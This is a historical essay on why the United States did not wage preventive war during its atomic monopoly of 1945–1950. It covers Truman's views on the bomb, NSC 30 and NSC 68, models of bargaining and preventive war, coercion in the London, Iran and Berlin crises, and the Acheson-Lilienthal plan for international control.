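*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) found more interest in preventive war among officers than the public record suggests. Anderson, the main author of a 1947 report on the bombing of Japan, argued in it that an enemy commits "an overt act of war" by building a force intended to destroy the United States, so destroying that force before the enemy could use it would be self-defence. That definition would make almost any preventive war defensive. In a secret memorandum of April 1948, Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with atomic bombs. Colonel Matthew Deichelmann wrote in the Air Force's journal that an informed public would give the country's leaders the power to act first.

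The idea reached Truman through a report on Operation Crossroads, the atomic tests at Bikini atoll in 1946. An evaluation board under Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that the United States needed to revise its traditional view of what counts as aggression and be ready to take offensive measures before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this change. When they sent him the report, they bracketed the relevant paragraphs and wrote that the choice was political and his to make. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, explained in a covering letter that the paragraphs concerned a new law that would require the president, after consulting his cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent or hinder an atomic attack. Truman decided not to release the report.

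Gentile takes Forrestal's "retaliation" to mean a surprise attack, and concludes that preventive war fitted comfortably with how officers thought about air power. It did, but most of the passages he quotes concern an enemy preparing to strike, so they are arguments for pre-emption. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, calls a situation pre-emptive when both sides would rather strike first than be struck, and preventive when only the side that expects to lose ground wants war now. The study warns that a cautious leader may see no difference, since a rival's rearmament can look like an attack already under way.

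Until August 1949 the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, so an American strike could not have pre-empted an atomic attack. Compton's board was therefore writing mainly about the years after the monopoly, when there would be enemy bombers to catch on the ground, and was not proposing a way to keep the monopoly. In a 1946 paper since published by the State Department, officials did start from the temporary nature of the American lead. They argued that American pre-eminence would wane and that the United States should therefore take all possible action before other nations had atomic weapons. They went on to discuss the United Nations commission on atomic energy, so the action they urged was diplomatic.

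### Truman and the custody of the bombs

On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and disliked killing "all those kids". President and the Bomb's *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* pairs this entry with a note written the same day by General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff. Marshall wrote that a third bomb was not to be released on Japan without the president's express authority.

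The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the bombs under a civilian commission. In the spring of 1948, after communists took power in Czechoslovakia, the armed forces asked for custody, meaning legal and physical possession. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) traces this dispute as part of a larger argument about Truman's feelings towards the bomb. When the request first came up, Truman told the commissioners that the military might have a point, but that he never wanted to use the weapons again.

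The two sides met Truman on 21 July 1948, four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Forrestal argued that divided control could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack, and that crews needed to handle the bombs they would have to use. He said the military could also spread the bombs among several bases and would help improve their design. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, replied that only his staff had the necessary expertise, and that the larger issue was civilian control. Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force, compared the bomb to goods that salesmen improve by listening to customers. According to Lilienthal's diary, which Wellerstein quotes, Truman answered that "this isn't a military weapon" because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, complained that 98% of spending on atomic energy went on weapons,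 which made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he had refused the military's request for custody of the bombs.

Civilian custody prevented a general from starting an atomic war on his own, but it restrained a president much less. The Act, as quoted in President and the Bomb's *1952 FRUS Staff Study* (1952), let him direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought it necessary. If Truman had wanted a preventive war, the arrangement would have delayed him somewhat and made his plans a little harder to keep secret.

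### NSC 30 and the decision not to decide

In May 1948 Royall asked the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign and defence officials, whether the United States meant to use atomic weapons in a war. He had heard people question their use on moral grounds, and he did not know who would give the order. Others were also unsure who had that authority. *President and the Bomb* quotes Edmund Gullion of the State Department suggesting that it must lie with the president, the Council and the Joint Chiefs together.

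The Council's staff replied on 10 September with a paper known as NSC 30. In the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, they recommended that nobody decide in advance whether, when or in what circumstances to use the bomb. The armed forces should plan to use it, and the president would decide when he thought a decision necessary. The staff gave three main reasons for avoiding the question:

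- A debate would put a moral issue before the American public at a time when people could not yet see what was at stake.
- If Soviet officials came to doubt that the United States would use the bomb, the doubt might provoke the aggression that American policy was trying to prevent.
- Western Europe felt safe enough to rebuild largely because the American bomb balanced Soviet military power.

NSC 30 concerned what to do once hostilities had begun. It neither proposed nor ruled out starting a war, and it opposed even public discussion of the bomb. George Allen thought the public would be less squeamish than the NSC staff feared. His *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs* (1948) predicted that Americans might force a reluctant president to use the bomb, because they would not accept casualties that a shorter war could avoid. If he was right, public opinion was an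 obstacle to starting a war but not to using atomic weapons once one had begun.

### Did Truman detest the bomb?

Wellerstein argues that Truman, despite his reputation for defending Hiroshima without regret, was possibly the most anti-nuclear American president of the twentieth century. On this account, Truman thought Hiroshima was mainly a military target and understood only afterwards that he had agreed to destroy a city. The shock made him keep the weapons under his own control so that nobody would use them again. Politics at home and abroad then limited how far he could act on his aversion to them.

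The argument has been well received, and the book won the 2026 Truman Book Award. Lauder, in *The Burden of the Bomb*, finds the argument persuasive because Wellerstein relies on notes from the time and distrusts later memoirs. Ross, in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, calls the book a major contribution. He lists several of Truman's decisions that are hard to reconcile with the thesis, including his support for further tests and for the hydrogen bomb, but accepts that Truman's broader intentions were clear. He also finds the book less thorough on 1945 to 1950 than on Hiroshima and Korea, which makes it less useful for explaining the monopoly.

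Truman's dislike of the bomb is well documented. Wallace recorded it in 1945 and Lilienthal in 1948. Lilienthal had reasons to remember Truman as an ally in the custody dispute, but Forrestal, who was on the other side of that dispute, noted something similar. In September 1948 Truman told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to order the bomb's use, but assured them that he would if it became necessary. He had also said that if Stalin could see one of the new bombs explode, there would be no question of another war, so he saw value in frightening the Soviets. He may have detested the bomb and still been willing to use it in a war that somebody else started.

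The link between Truman's feelings and his policy is less certain. Lauder regrets that Wellerstein does not discuss the political scientist Warner Schilling, who argued that presidents make the smallest decision they can to keep their options open. Lauder thinks Schilling's idea supports the book, but it also offers a rival explanation for some of the evidence. NSC 30 would have appealed to a president who disliked the bomb or to one who merely disliked committing himself. In an interview with the American Institute of Physics (AIP's *Q&A*, 2026), Wellerstein says that such questions can only be interpreted, and that he tries to mark where he makes a leap.

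Truman rejected preventive war in his memoirs, writing, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman wrote this in hindsight, after deterrence had become the accepted doctrine. Truman could at least imagine the alternative. In a private note of January 1952, he drafted but never sent an ultimatum threatening the Soviet Union and China with all-out war and the destruction of their cities.

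### NSC 68 and the debate after Joe-1

The government first set out full reasons against preventive war in April 1950, more than seven months after the Soviet test. They appeared in *NSC 68*, a National Security Council review of American strategy whose main author was Paul Nitze of the State Department. *NSC 68* compared four courses: continuing as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, going to war, and rapidly building up Western strength. It recommended the build-up.

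Nitze's group took the case for war seriously. Supporters of war argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and was holding back its army only because that suited Moscow. Some added that democracies would never mobilise properly without a war. Nitze's group called this a powerful argument in the light of history.

NSC 68 objected first on military grounds. The United States could attack only with atomic weapons, and the paper did not expect these to make the Kremlin surrender. In an earlier chapter, it doubted that even destroying all the planned targets would do so, or would keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe. It expected a long war that would devastate the countries the United States was trying to protect.

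Nitze's group also thought a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and "morally corrosive". Western Europeans would be even more likely to doubt that the war was just, especially after a Soviet occupation. Victory would leave the United States trying to build a stable order among nations that resented how it had won. The group concluded that these considerations ruled out an attack unless a Soviet attack was under way or imminent. This left pre-emption open, and the group wanted American forces ready to strike before an enemy blow landed. It also recorded that the United States was not prepared to use atomic threats to coerce the Soviet Union into acceptable agreements.

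NSC 68 is good evidence of which arguments officials thought would persuade, but it was a case for rearmament, which depended on making both war and the existing budget look like bad choices. Truman did not adopt it when he received it on 7 April. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, the outbreak of the Korean War in June led him to approve it, and the next defence budget tripled.

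Officials continued to discuss preventive war after rejecting it on paper. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) uses declassified files to trace the debate from 1949 to 1954, and finds that officers and senior civilians seriously considered exploiting the American advantage before Soviet bombers could destroy American cities. In his account, they acted cautiously in 1950 and 1951 because they felt too weak for a showdown, and became more willing to risk one as the military build-up took effect. In September 1953 President Eisenhower asked his Secretary of State whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. Eisenhower formally rejected preventive war in late 1954.

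Trachtenberg's evidence weakens any claim that American officials found preventive war unthinkable. But most of it comes from the period of superiority, when the Soviet Union already had bombs and the aim of a preventive war was to win before it had many more. The evidence does little to explain why hardly anyone in government argued in 1947 for stopping the Soviet Union from building its first bomb.

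### The theory of preventive war

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments should usually be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in 2006 why bargaining can fail when power shifts quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states are dividing something worth 100 this year and 100 next year. If the stronger state attacks now, it has an 80% chance of winning and keeping all 200, but it would lose 20 in the fighting. Attacking now is worth 140 to it (80% of 200, less 20). If it waits, its chance of winning falls to 40%, and a war next year would be worth only 20 (40% of 100, less 20).

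The rival can offer the stronger state all 100 this year, but next year it will have no reason to offer more than 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to the stronger state, less than it expects from war, so it attacks. Both would do better under a deal that gave the stronger state 150 and the rival 50, since the rival can expect only 20 from a war now (20% of 200, minus its own losses of 20). But that deal would require the rival to give up 50 next year, when it would otherwise need to give up only 20. The deal fails because the rival cannot bind itself to do this. Powell calls this inability a commitment problem.

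Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added in 2014 that a shift in power often comes from a state's choice to build weapons. If the stronger state can see its rival building weapons that would harm it more than a preventive war would, its threat of war is credible, and the rival should give up the project without a war. If the stronger state cannot see the project clearly, the rival may gamble on finishing in secret, and the stronger state may attack on a mistaken suspicion. If a preventive war would harm the stronger state more than the weapons would, the threat is not credible and the rival builds anyway.

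Two of these conditions for a successful threat were missing between 1945 and 1949. The United States could not see how far the Soviet project had progressed, and it would probably have lost Western Europe in a war to stop the project. On this theory, Stalin had good reasons to go ahead, whatever Truman felt about the bomb.

### A worked illustration

A simplified condition shows what an official would have had to believe. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are again invented. An attack pays only if

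(chance the rival would otherwise succeed) × (chance the attack stops it) × (loss from its success) > cost of the war.

Suppose the rival's success would cause a loss of 100 and war would cause a loss of 30. If the rival has a 90% chance of succeeding and an attack has a 40% chance of stopping it, the attack prevents an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.4 × 100 = 36. This exceeds the loss from war by 6, so the attack is worthwhile. If the attack has only a 20% chance of working, it prevents an expected loss of 18 and is not worthwhile.

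An official can also wait. Suppose that more bombs and better intelligence would raise the attack's chance of working from 40% to 50% within a year. The rival may get its weapon during that year, after which it is too late to attack. If the official puts that chance at 5%, there is an 85% chance that the rival would get the weapon later if it were not attacked, so an attack next year avoids an expected loss of 0.85 × 0.5 × 100 = 42.5. The war has a 95% chance of happening, so the expected loss from it is 28.5. Waiting is therefore worth 42.5 − 28.5 = 14, more than twice as much as attacking now.

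If the official instead thinks the rival has a 60% chance of succeeding within the year, waiting is worth only 3, and attacking now is better. With these numbers, the two options are equal when the chance is 45%. Expecting a long monopoly therefore makes war less urgent, even for an official who is sure the rival will eventually succeed and has no moral objection to attacking. An official who reasoned this way and trusted the CIA's last estimate before Joe-1 would have waited.

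The terms were open to dispute. To "stop" a programme might only mean delaying it. Blackwell reports that Quester considered preventive war far from a permanent solution, because the knowledge of how to build a bomb would survive and other countries could try to build one. If an attack delayed the programme by only a few years, the loss avoided would be much smaller than 100. The size of the loss also depended on what Stalin would do with a bomb. The diplomat George Kennan thought Stalin much less reckless than Hitler, and the Office of Net Assessment study cites this view as part of the reason advocates of preventive war never got a serious hearing.

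### Weighing the explanations

Historians have offered at least five reasons why Washington did not attack. They overlap, but each would lead one to expect something different.

| Explanation | What officials should have done if it is right | What happened | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak means | Become readier to attack as bombs multiplied | The stock grew from 13 to 299 in three years, and policy stayed the same | A study of an attack on Soviet atomic plants, with reasons for shelving it |
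| Moral aversion | Refused even when an attack looked likely to work | Truman expressed horror in private; NSC 68 gave moral grounds separately | Truman turning down a plan that his officers expected to succeed |
| Public opinion | Avoided open talk of war but considered it in secret | The administration disowned Matthews, and Vandenberg removed Anderson | Notes of political advice to Truman on the question |
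| War-weariness | Become readier for any war as 1945 receded | The forces shrank fast after 1945; open advocacy came in 1950, during a new war | Officials' views on starting a non-atomic war |
| Misjudged time | Become more interested once the Soviet bomb had arrived | Discussion of preventive war grew after August 1949 | A paper from 1946 to 1948 putting the question off because years remained |

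Until about the middle of 1948, military weakness is enough to explain why Washington rejected preventive war, without any argument about morality or timing. The United States had only a handful of bombs, and nobody could find the plants it would have needed to attack. Weakness explains less after that. By the spring of 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs, though Nitze's group still doubted that they would be enough, and the Soviet Union had bombs too. The American buildup and the end of the monopoly came so close together that it is hard to tell what a stronger United States would have done while it alone had the bomb.

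Quester gives most weight to morality. As Blackwell summarises his thesis, a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. The Office of Net Assessment study also ranks moral aversion to starting a war as probably the most important cause, but it was written by someone who worked at the University of Maryland, where Quester taught, so the agreement may not be independent. The thesis fits NSC 68 well, but it has to account for the American bombing of Japanese cities only a few years earlier. Most Americans who objected to preventive war objected to striking first, whereas Truman's private remarks were about killing civilians, which would happen no matter who began the war. An official could hold one objection without the other, and the advocates of pre-emption on the planning staffs evidently did.

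War-weariness is the weakest of the five explanations for the whole period. It helps explain why the army went home in 1946 and why budgets fell, which left the military weak. But in June 1950 Truman sent troops to Korea within days of the invasion, and the country accepted it. Public opinion probably mattered more by discouraging discussion of preventive war than by defeating a proposal for it. NSC 30 opposed public debate even about using the bomb in a war that had already begun, so officials were unlikely to invite a debate about starting one.

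This reticence partly answers Quester's question about why people discussed the option so little. Secrecy was another reason. Outsiders and most planners did not know how many bombs existed, so hardly anyone could judge whether an attack would work. The strategist Bernard Brodie later wrote that before 1950 preventive war had been a "live issue" among a very small but earnest minority, which fits the record better than the view that nobody discussed it or that support was widespread.

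The evidence that Washington rejected preventive war because it misjudged how long the monopoly would last is mixed. Interest in preventive war grew after the first Soviet atomic test, as it should have if officials had been relying on a long monopoly, but the Korean War began ten months later and would have encouraged such talk anyway. Officials who expected a longer monopoly were also not consistently more opposed to war. Groves expected the longest monopoly and still wrote the earliest case for attacking, while Bush and Conant, who expected a short one, favoured international control.

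A correct forecast of the first Soviet test might not have changed much. If the CIA had known in June 1947 that the Soviets would test a bomb in August 1949, the case for acting would have been urgent when the United States had only 13 bombs and no reliable list of targets. By the summer of 1948 it had 50 bombs and improved designs on the way, but the Soviet production reactor had started up in June. There was at most about a year in which an attack could have been both strong enough to matter and early enough to prevent the test, and for most of that year Soviet troops surrounded the American garrison in Berlin.

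## Crises from 1945 to 1949: what the monopoly won in bargaining

The United States could profit from the bomb without starting a war if fear of it made the Soviet government give way. Political scientists divide coercion into deterrence, which stops a rival from acting, and compellence, which makes a rival act, for instance by withdrawing its troops. Most theorists think compellence is harder, and Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, note that studies of past crises support this view. American officials wanted both to compel Soviet concessions in Eastern Europe and to deter the Soviet army from advancing. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with atomic weapons. Historians therefore have to judge the bomb's influence from hints and from what Stalin did and did not do.

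### London, September 1945

The foreign ministers of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met in London on 11 September 1945, five weeks after Hiroshima, to prepare peace treaties with Germany's wartime allies in Europe. James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, would not discuss treaties for Romania and Bulgaria until their pro-Soviet governments took in other parties. He hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more flexible, but the nearest he came to a threat was a joke at a reception. According to American Foreign Relations, he told Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket unless the stalling stopped. Molotov replied with dismissive jokes.

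Stalin directed Molotov by cable, and *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov, 1999) quotes his instructions at length. On 12 September he told Molotov to concede nothing on Romania, and the next day he wrote that they should not be afraid of a conference that settled nothing. On 27 September he demanded "absolute adamancy" and added that a failure would be Byrnes's failure. The meeting broke up in early October without even a joint statement. Byrnes had not changed the governments of Romania and Bulgaria, and Molotov had not obtained a share in controlling Japan or the trusteeship he wanted over Tripolitania, in western Libya.

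Pechatnov believes that Stalin was especially tough in order to devalue the American "atomic ace". The evidence for this motive is indirect. In the September orders, Stalin argued about Romania, about American control of Japan, and about Molotov's mistake in letting France and China discuss treaties that the Potsdam agreement had reserved for others. He was also suspicious when Byrnes proposed, without any threat, a treaty to keep Germany disarmed for 20 to 25 years. Stalin saw a plot to give the United States a lasting role in Europe, and he attached a condition about Japan that he could hardly have expected Byrnes to accept. He would probably have been difficult in London even without the bomb.

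By December Stalin had made toughness a general rule, calling for "tenacity and steadfastness" in a cable to Molotov and three other Soviet leaders. In his interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Holloway explains that Stalin reasoned that if the Americans and British came to think they could intimidate the Soviet Union, they would keep doing it. Even a small concession was dangerous because it would invite the next demand. A hint of atomic pressure could therefore make Stalin less willing to settle a question he might otherwise have settled.

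### Iran, 1946

Soviet troops had occupied northern Iran during the war and stayed past their withdrawal deadline of 2 March 1946. Iran took its case to the United Nations with American support, and the last Soviet soldiers left by May. Truman said years later that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but State Department historians could not find one. No atomic threat is on record, and the American stockpile was still tiny.

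Iran is still the best candidate for successful compellence in these years, because Soviet soldiers gave up ground they already held. But Stalin had reasons to withdraw besides the atomic bomb. Iran had promised him an oil agreement, the dispute was embarrassing him at the United Nations, and Iran mattered far less to him than Germany. The oil agreement cannot explain why Soviet troops stayed out after Iran went back on it. By then, Stalin was most likely held back by the risk of a war with the West, in which atomic bombs were one danger among several.

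Stalin retreated in a similar way elsewhere. The political scientist Paul Avey lists several cases in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter on why a state without nuclear weapons would confront one that has them. On 16 August 1945, a week after Nagasaki, Stalin asked Truman for an occupation zone in Japan. Truman refused, and on 27 August the Soviet command forbade its forces to send any ship or aircraft to Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost main island. In August 1946 Stalin demanded a revision of the treaty governing the Turkish Straits and moved some troops, then dropped the matter when Turkey, Britain and the United States objected. Until 1947 he also told the French and Italian communist parties to work within coalition governments.

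### The Berlin blockade, 1948 to 1949

In the Berlin crisis, Stalin was the one trying to force concessions. On 1 June 1948 the Western powers agreed to set up a West German state, and on 18 June they announced a new currency for their zones. Stalin cut the land and water routes to the Western sectors of Berlin to make the Western powers reopen the question of Germany's future or leave the city. Washington wanted to stay in Berlin, go ahead with the new state and avoid war.

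The Soviet Union was then fourteen months from its first test. Avey argues that Stalin could not wait that long because West Germany, with its industry, would by then have joined a Western bloc. Molotov said on the eve of the blockade that losing in Germany would mean having lost the last war. Stalin therefore acted while the Americans still had their monopoly, but in a way that gave them little reason to use the bomb.

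In March 1948 Stalin tested the Western reaction by having Soviet officials reduce the number of trains to Berlin. After the full blockade began, Soviet fighters did not seriously interfere with the airlift. Soviet officers continued to staff the joint centre that managed the air routes, and they did not jam the Western radars, which would have done much to cripple the airlift. Stalin also let food, coal and other goods into the western sectors from the surrounding Soviet zone. American intelligence officers judged in October 1948 that trade with the East still met most of the western sectors' needs. The historian Victor Gobarev, who worked in the Russian archives, found that the Soviet forces in Germany had no orders to prepare an attack.

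The American atomic signal was weak. On 15 July Washington announced that it was sending sixty B-29 bombers to Britain, and two groups arrived by the end of the month. Holloway calls this the most overt use of the bomb in support of American foreign policy in these years, meant to show that the United States would defend Western Europe with atomic weapons if necessary. But the aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, and none went with them. American Foreign Relations says that mechanics may have modified the aircraft, but Avey counts only 30 to 35 atomic-capable bombers before mid-1948, all in one group based in New Mexico. Soviet intelligence probably knew that the bombers sent to Britain posed no atomic threat.

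Moscow did not visibly respond to the B-29s. Avey thinks Stalin would have learned little even from armed bombers, because he already expected the Americans to use atomic weapons if a war began. The dates support this view. Soviet leaders approved new anti-aircraft forces, mainly for Moscow, on 30 June, two weeks before Washington tried to intimidate them by announcing the bombers. Gobarev thinks fear of an atomic attack growing out of the Berlin crisis probably prompted the decision.

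Stalin's restraint may have had other causes. Officials on both sides doubted at first that aircraft could supply a city, so he could expect to win without fighting. The Soviet zone also profited from trading with West Berlin and could not have sealed it off completely. These reasons explain his restraint in the summer of 1948 better than in the following spring, when the airlift was succeeding and he had to choose between escalating and giving up. He lifted the blockade in return for a meeting of foreign ministers, although the creation of the West German state went ahead. At the meeting, the Soviet Union accepted an obligation to keep the routes to Berlin working.

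Avey acknowledges that he found little direct evidence that Soviet leaders discussed an American atomic response when they made their decisions about Berlin. He infers their caution from what they did and from what they said about the bomb at other times.

### What Stalin said in public and in private

In September 1946 the Soviet press published Stalin's answers to questions from Alexander Werth, a British journalist in Moscow. Stalin wrote that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. American planners believed something close to the second claim. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Stalin also knew from Fuchs roughly how few bombs the United States had.

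In private Stalin took the weapon more seriously. Avey collects several of his remarks. He called the bomb a "powerful thing" and told his scientists that Hiroshima had broken the balance. After the Soviet test he said that if it had come a year or eighteen months later, the bomb might have been "tested" on the Soviet Union. Gromyko recalled that the General Staff feared what the Americans could do to Soviet cities with only ten to fifteen bombs, a number the United States reached in 1947. Much of this comes from memoirs and later recollections by people who had reason to exaggerate the danger, because doing so made ending it look like a greater achievement. Stalin's spending on air defence and on his own bomb is more reliable evidence that he was afraid.

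Historians disagree about what Stalin feared. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that the bomb drove the two powers into confrontation. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of the book, Stalin was sure that the Americans meant to use the bomb against his country, while Truman found that cooperation would be politically ruinous once the public knew about the atomic spies. Holloway thinks that Stalin expected no war for another twenty or thirty years and saw the bomb mainly as a tool of political pressure. Holloway's view fits the blockade better, since a leader who expected an imminent atomic attack would probably not have given the Americans a pretext in Berlin. On either view, the monopoly made Stalin want a bomb of his own and made him harder to negotiate with.

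If the monopoly restrained Stalin, he should have become bolder when it ended. On 24 September 1949, the day after Truman announced the Soviet test, the Soviet leadership told Kim Il Sung not to attack South Korea. Four months later Stalin agreed to help him do so. Holloway gives more weight to the communist victory in China than to the Soviet bomb in explaining this change, although the timing suggests that the bomb made Stalin more willing to act. The Soviet Union still had very few bombs, and Stalin himself told Kim that the Chinese could now pay more attention to Korea.

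### Comparing many crises

Three crises are too few to separate the bomb's effect from other causes, so political scientists have looked for patterns in larger sets of cases. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann count threats, meaning cases in which one state demanded a change and threatened force. They score a threat as a success only if the target met every demand and the threatening state did not have to use force. Matthew Kroenig, like Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal before him, counts crises and asks which side came out ahead. Downes and Glaser count only threats to use nuclear weapons, whether stated or implied.

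| Study | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 210 threats between 1918 and 2001, making 242 pairs of threatener and target | Nuclear states succeeded in 20% of cases, other states in 32%. Where only the threatener had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16%, against 33% in all other cases |
| Beardsley and Asal | 79 pairs of states in 36 crises, with at least one nuclear state in each | A state facing a non-nuclear opponent was more likely to prevail; the advantage shrank or vanished when both had nuclear weapons |
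| Kroenig | 52 pairs in 20 crises, with nuclear weapons on both sides | The state with more weapons was more likely to prevail |
| Downes and Glaser | 10 nuclear threats in 9 cases since 1945 | 3 succeeded |

After also controlling for the balance of conventional forces, the stakes and earlier conflicts between the two states, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated a 29% probability of success for nuclear states and 41% for others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to coercion, which usually aims to take something or change a policy. A nuclear attack is a poor way to seize a city, and the stakes are rarely high enough for the target to believe that the coercer would accept the political consequences of one.

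They object that about 85% of the crises in the database Kroenig uses contain no coercive threat. For example, the database records the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although Washington had demanded nothing of Moscow. Kroenig replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that scholars have long accepted the database and that his result survives many different tests. The objection is still serious if the question is whether threats work, because a state can do well in a crisis without coercing anyone.

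These studies provide little evidence about the atomic monopoly. Sechser and Fuhrmann list no American threat between 1945 and 1961. Kroenig's main comparison covers only cases in which both sides had nuclear weapons, which excludes the monopoly. Downes and Glaser classify the American position in Berlin as deterrence and leave it out. Their only case from the monopoly years is the American threat to go on bombing Japan, which they count as a success. Beardsley and Asal's finding is the most relevant to a monopoly, but only about 6% of their cases involved a nuclear threat as Downes and Glaser define it.

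### Why the missing cases matter

The absence of American threats is a result of choices, which makes any success rate hard to interpret. Governments tend to make threats that they think will work, and a rival that expects to lose can give way early or never start the quarrel. Statisticians call the resulting distortion a selection effect.

The size of the demand matters too. A critic on Duck of Minerva imagines strong states that demand 90% of whatever is in dispute and weak states that demand 30%, with each kind succeeding half the time. If a refused demand wins nothing, the strong states gain 45% on average and the weak ones 15%, so power triples the winnings without changing the success rate.

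Looking only at the challenges that were mounted also hides any that the bomb deterred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Stalin considered ten moves against the West and dropped seven because he feared an atomic war. The bomb would have deterred 70% of the moves, but a historian who found only the other three would conclude that it had deterred none. The Berlin blockade may be one of the moves that remained after others were deterred.

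Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for selection effects in several ways. If nuclear states failed more often because they picked harder fights, their demands should have concerned territory or leadership more often than other states' demands did. Instead, 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned these issues, compared with 72% of other states' demands. A statistical model that estimated both whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would succeed produced the same overall result. Beardsley replied in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* that the earlier choice to build nuclear weapons matters more. Ambitious states and states in dangerous places are more likely to build them, which could bias the estimated effect of having them.

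Downes and Glaser think that selection makes the outcomes of most crises unpredictable. A state that knows its opponent has the bomb takes this into account before entering a crisis, so the states that go ahead are usually resolute. The bomb should change the result mainly when it comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan. Stalin had known about the American project for years, and he chose the place, timing and limits of the Berlin blockade with the monopoly in mind, so on this theory we shouldn't expect the bomb to have decided the outcome. They also doubt that large concessions made before a crisis have gone unnoticed, and say they know of none. This answers the worry about concessions but not the one about challenges that were never made, because Stalin could have dropped a plan without ever writing it down.

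### What the monopoly deterred and what it failed to compel

The monopoly may have deterred small Soviet steps that could have led to war, such as shooting at the airlift or sending troops back into Iran. Stalin had the local strength for either and stopped short of both. He also had other reasons for restraint, since he had a ruined country to rebuild and knew what American industry had produced in the last war. The monopoly may also have prevented a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, as people often claim, but the case for that is weaker. Few senior American officials at the time expected Stalin to start a war deliberately, and his own forecasts suggest that he did not want one soon.

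The monopoly was much less successful at compellence. It did not loosen the Soviet hold on Romania, Bulgaria or the rest of Eastern Europe, and transport aircraft rather than the bomb defeated the Berlin blockade. Washington never tied a clear demand to a clear atomic threat, so we cannot conclude that such a threat would have failed, only that possessing the bomb and hinting at its use were not enough. Holloway concludes that the hints made Stalin more cautious about using force but less willing to compromise, because he feared looking weak.

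The bomb may have helped the United States more with its allies than with the Soviet Union. Holloway argues that it gave American leaders the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe, which they did in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. Stalin had blockaded Berlin partly to keep West Germany out of a Western bloc, but by the time he lifted the blockade in May, the Western powers had formed an alliance.

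## International control, secrecy and uranium: why no ban was enforced

During the crises of these years, Washington never demanded that Stalin stop building a bomb. American officials instead tried to prevent a Soviet bomb by negotiating for an international authority that would take over dangerous atomic work everywhere, keeping their methods secret, and buying up uranium before anyone else could.

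### The Acheson-Lilienthal scheme

The first ideas for international control were vague. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating, but he did not explain how control would work. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush proposed introducing control in stages. Countries would first share basic science and then admit United Nations inspectors. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Byrnes took up a version of this plan once he saw that the bomb was not helping him negotiate with the Soviets.

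In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, which gave the detailed work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who then ran a government power company in Tennessee, chaired the group. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist, and the other three were executives from a telephone company, General Electric and the chemical firm Monsanto. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) recounts that the consultants first tried to design a system of inspection but ended by rejecting inspection as the main safeguard.

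Their main objection was that atomic power and atomic bombs require much the same plants and materials. A government that had promised not to make bombs could still legally run an enrichment plant, so inspectors would have to check that none of the product was diverted to bombs. A single gaseous diffusion plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Able scientists would not want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research might not recognise a factory that used a new process. Every country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat.

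The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the uranium mines and run all the plants that produced fissile material. It would also do its own research on explosives, so that its staff would know what to look for. Countries could still operate research reactors and power stations under licence. Uranium was the obvious material to control, because no other natural material can sustain a chain reaction and thorium is useful only to someone who already has uranium. Inspectors would no longer have to prove what a fissile-material plant was for, because it would be a violation for anyone but the Authority to run one.

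The Authority would spread its plants around the world, so that no government could become the only one with the means to make bombs by seizing the plants on its own soil. Baruch later estimated that a country might build a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The scheme therefore offered other countries about a year's warning at best.

One part of the scheme was technically unsound. The consultants hoped to "denature" the fuel for power stations by mixing in an isotope that would make it unusable in bombs, although they admitted that a country with enough skill could remove the isotope. Zaidi and Dafoe call the idea highly speculative and say that history has not borne it out. Groves criticised it soon after publication, even though he had signed the letter that forwarded the report to Byrnes.

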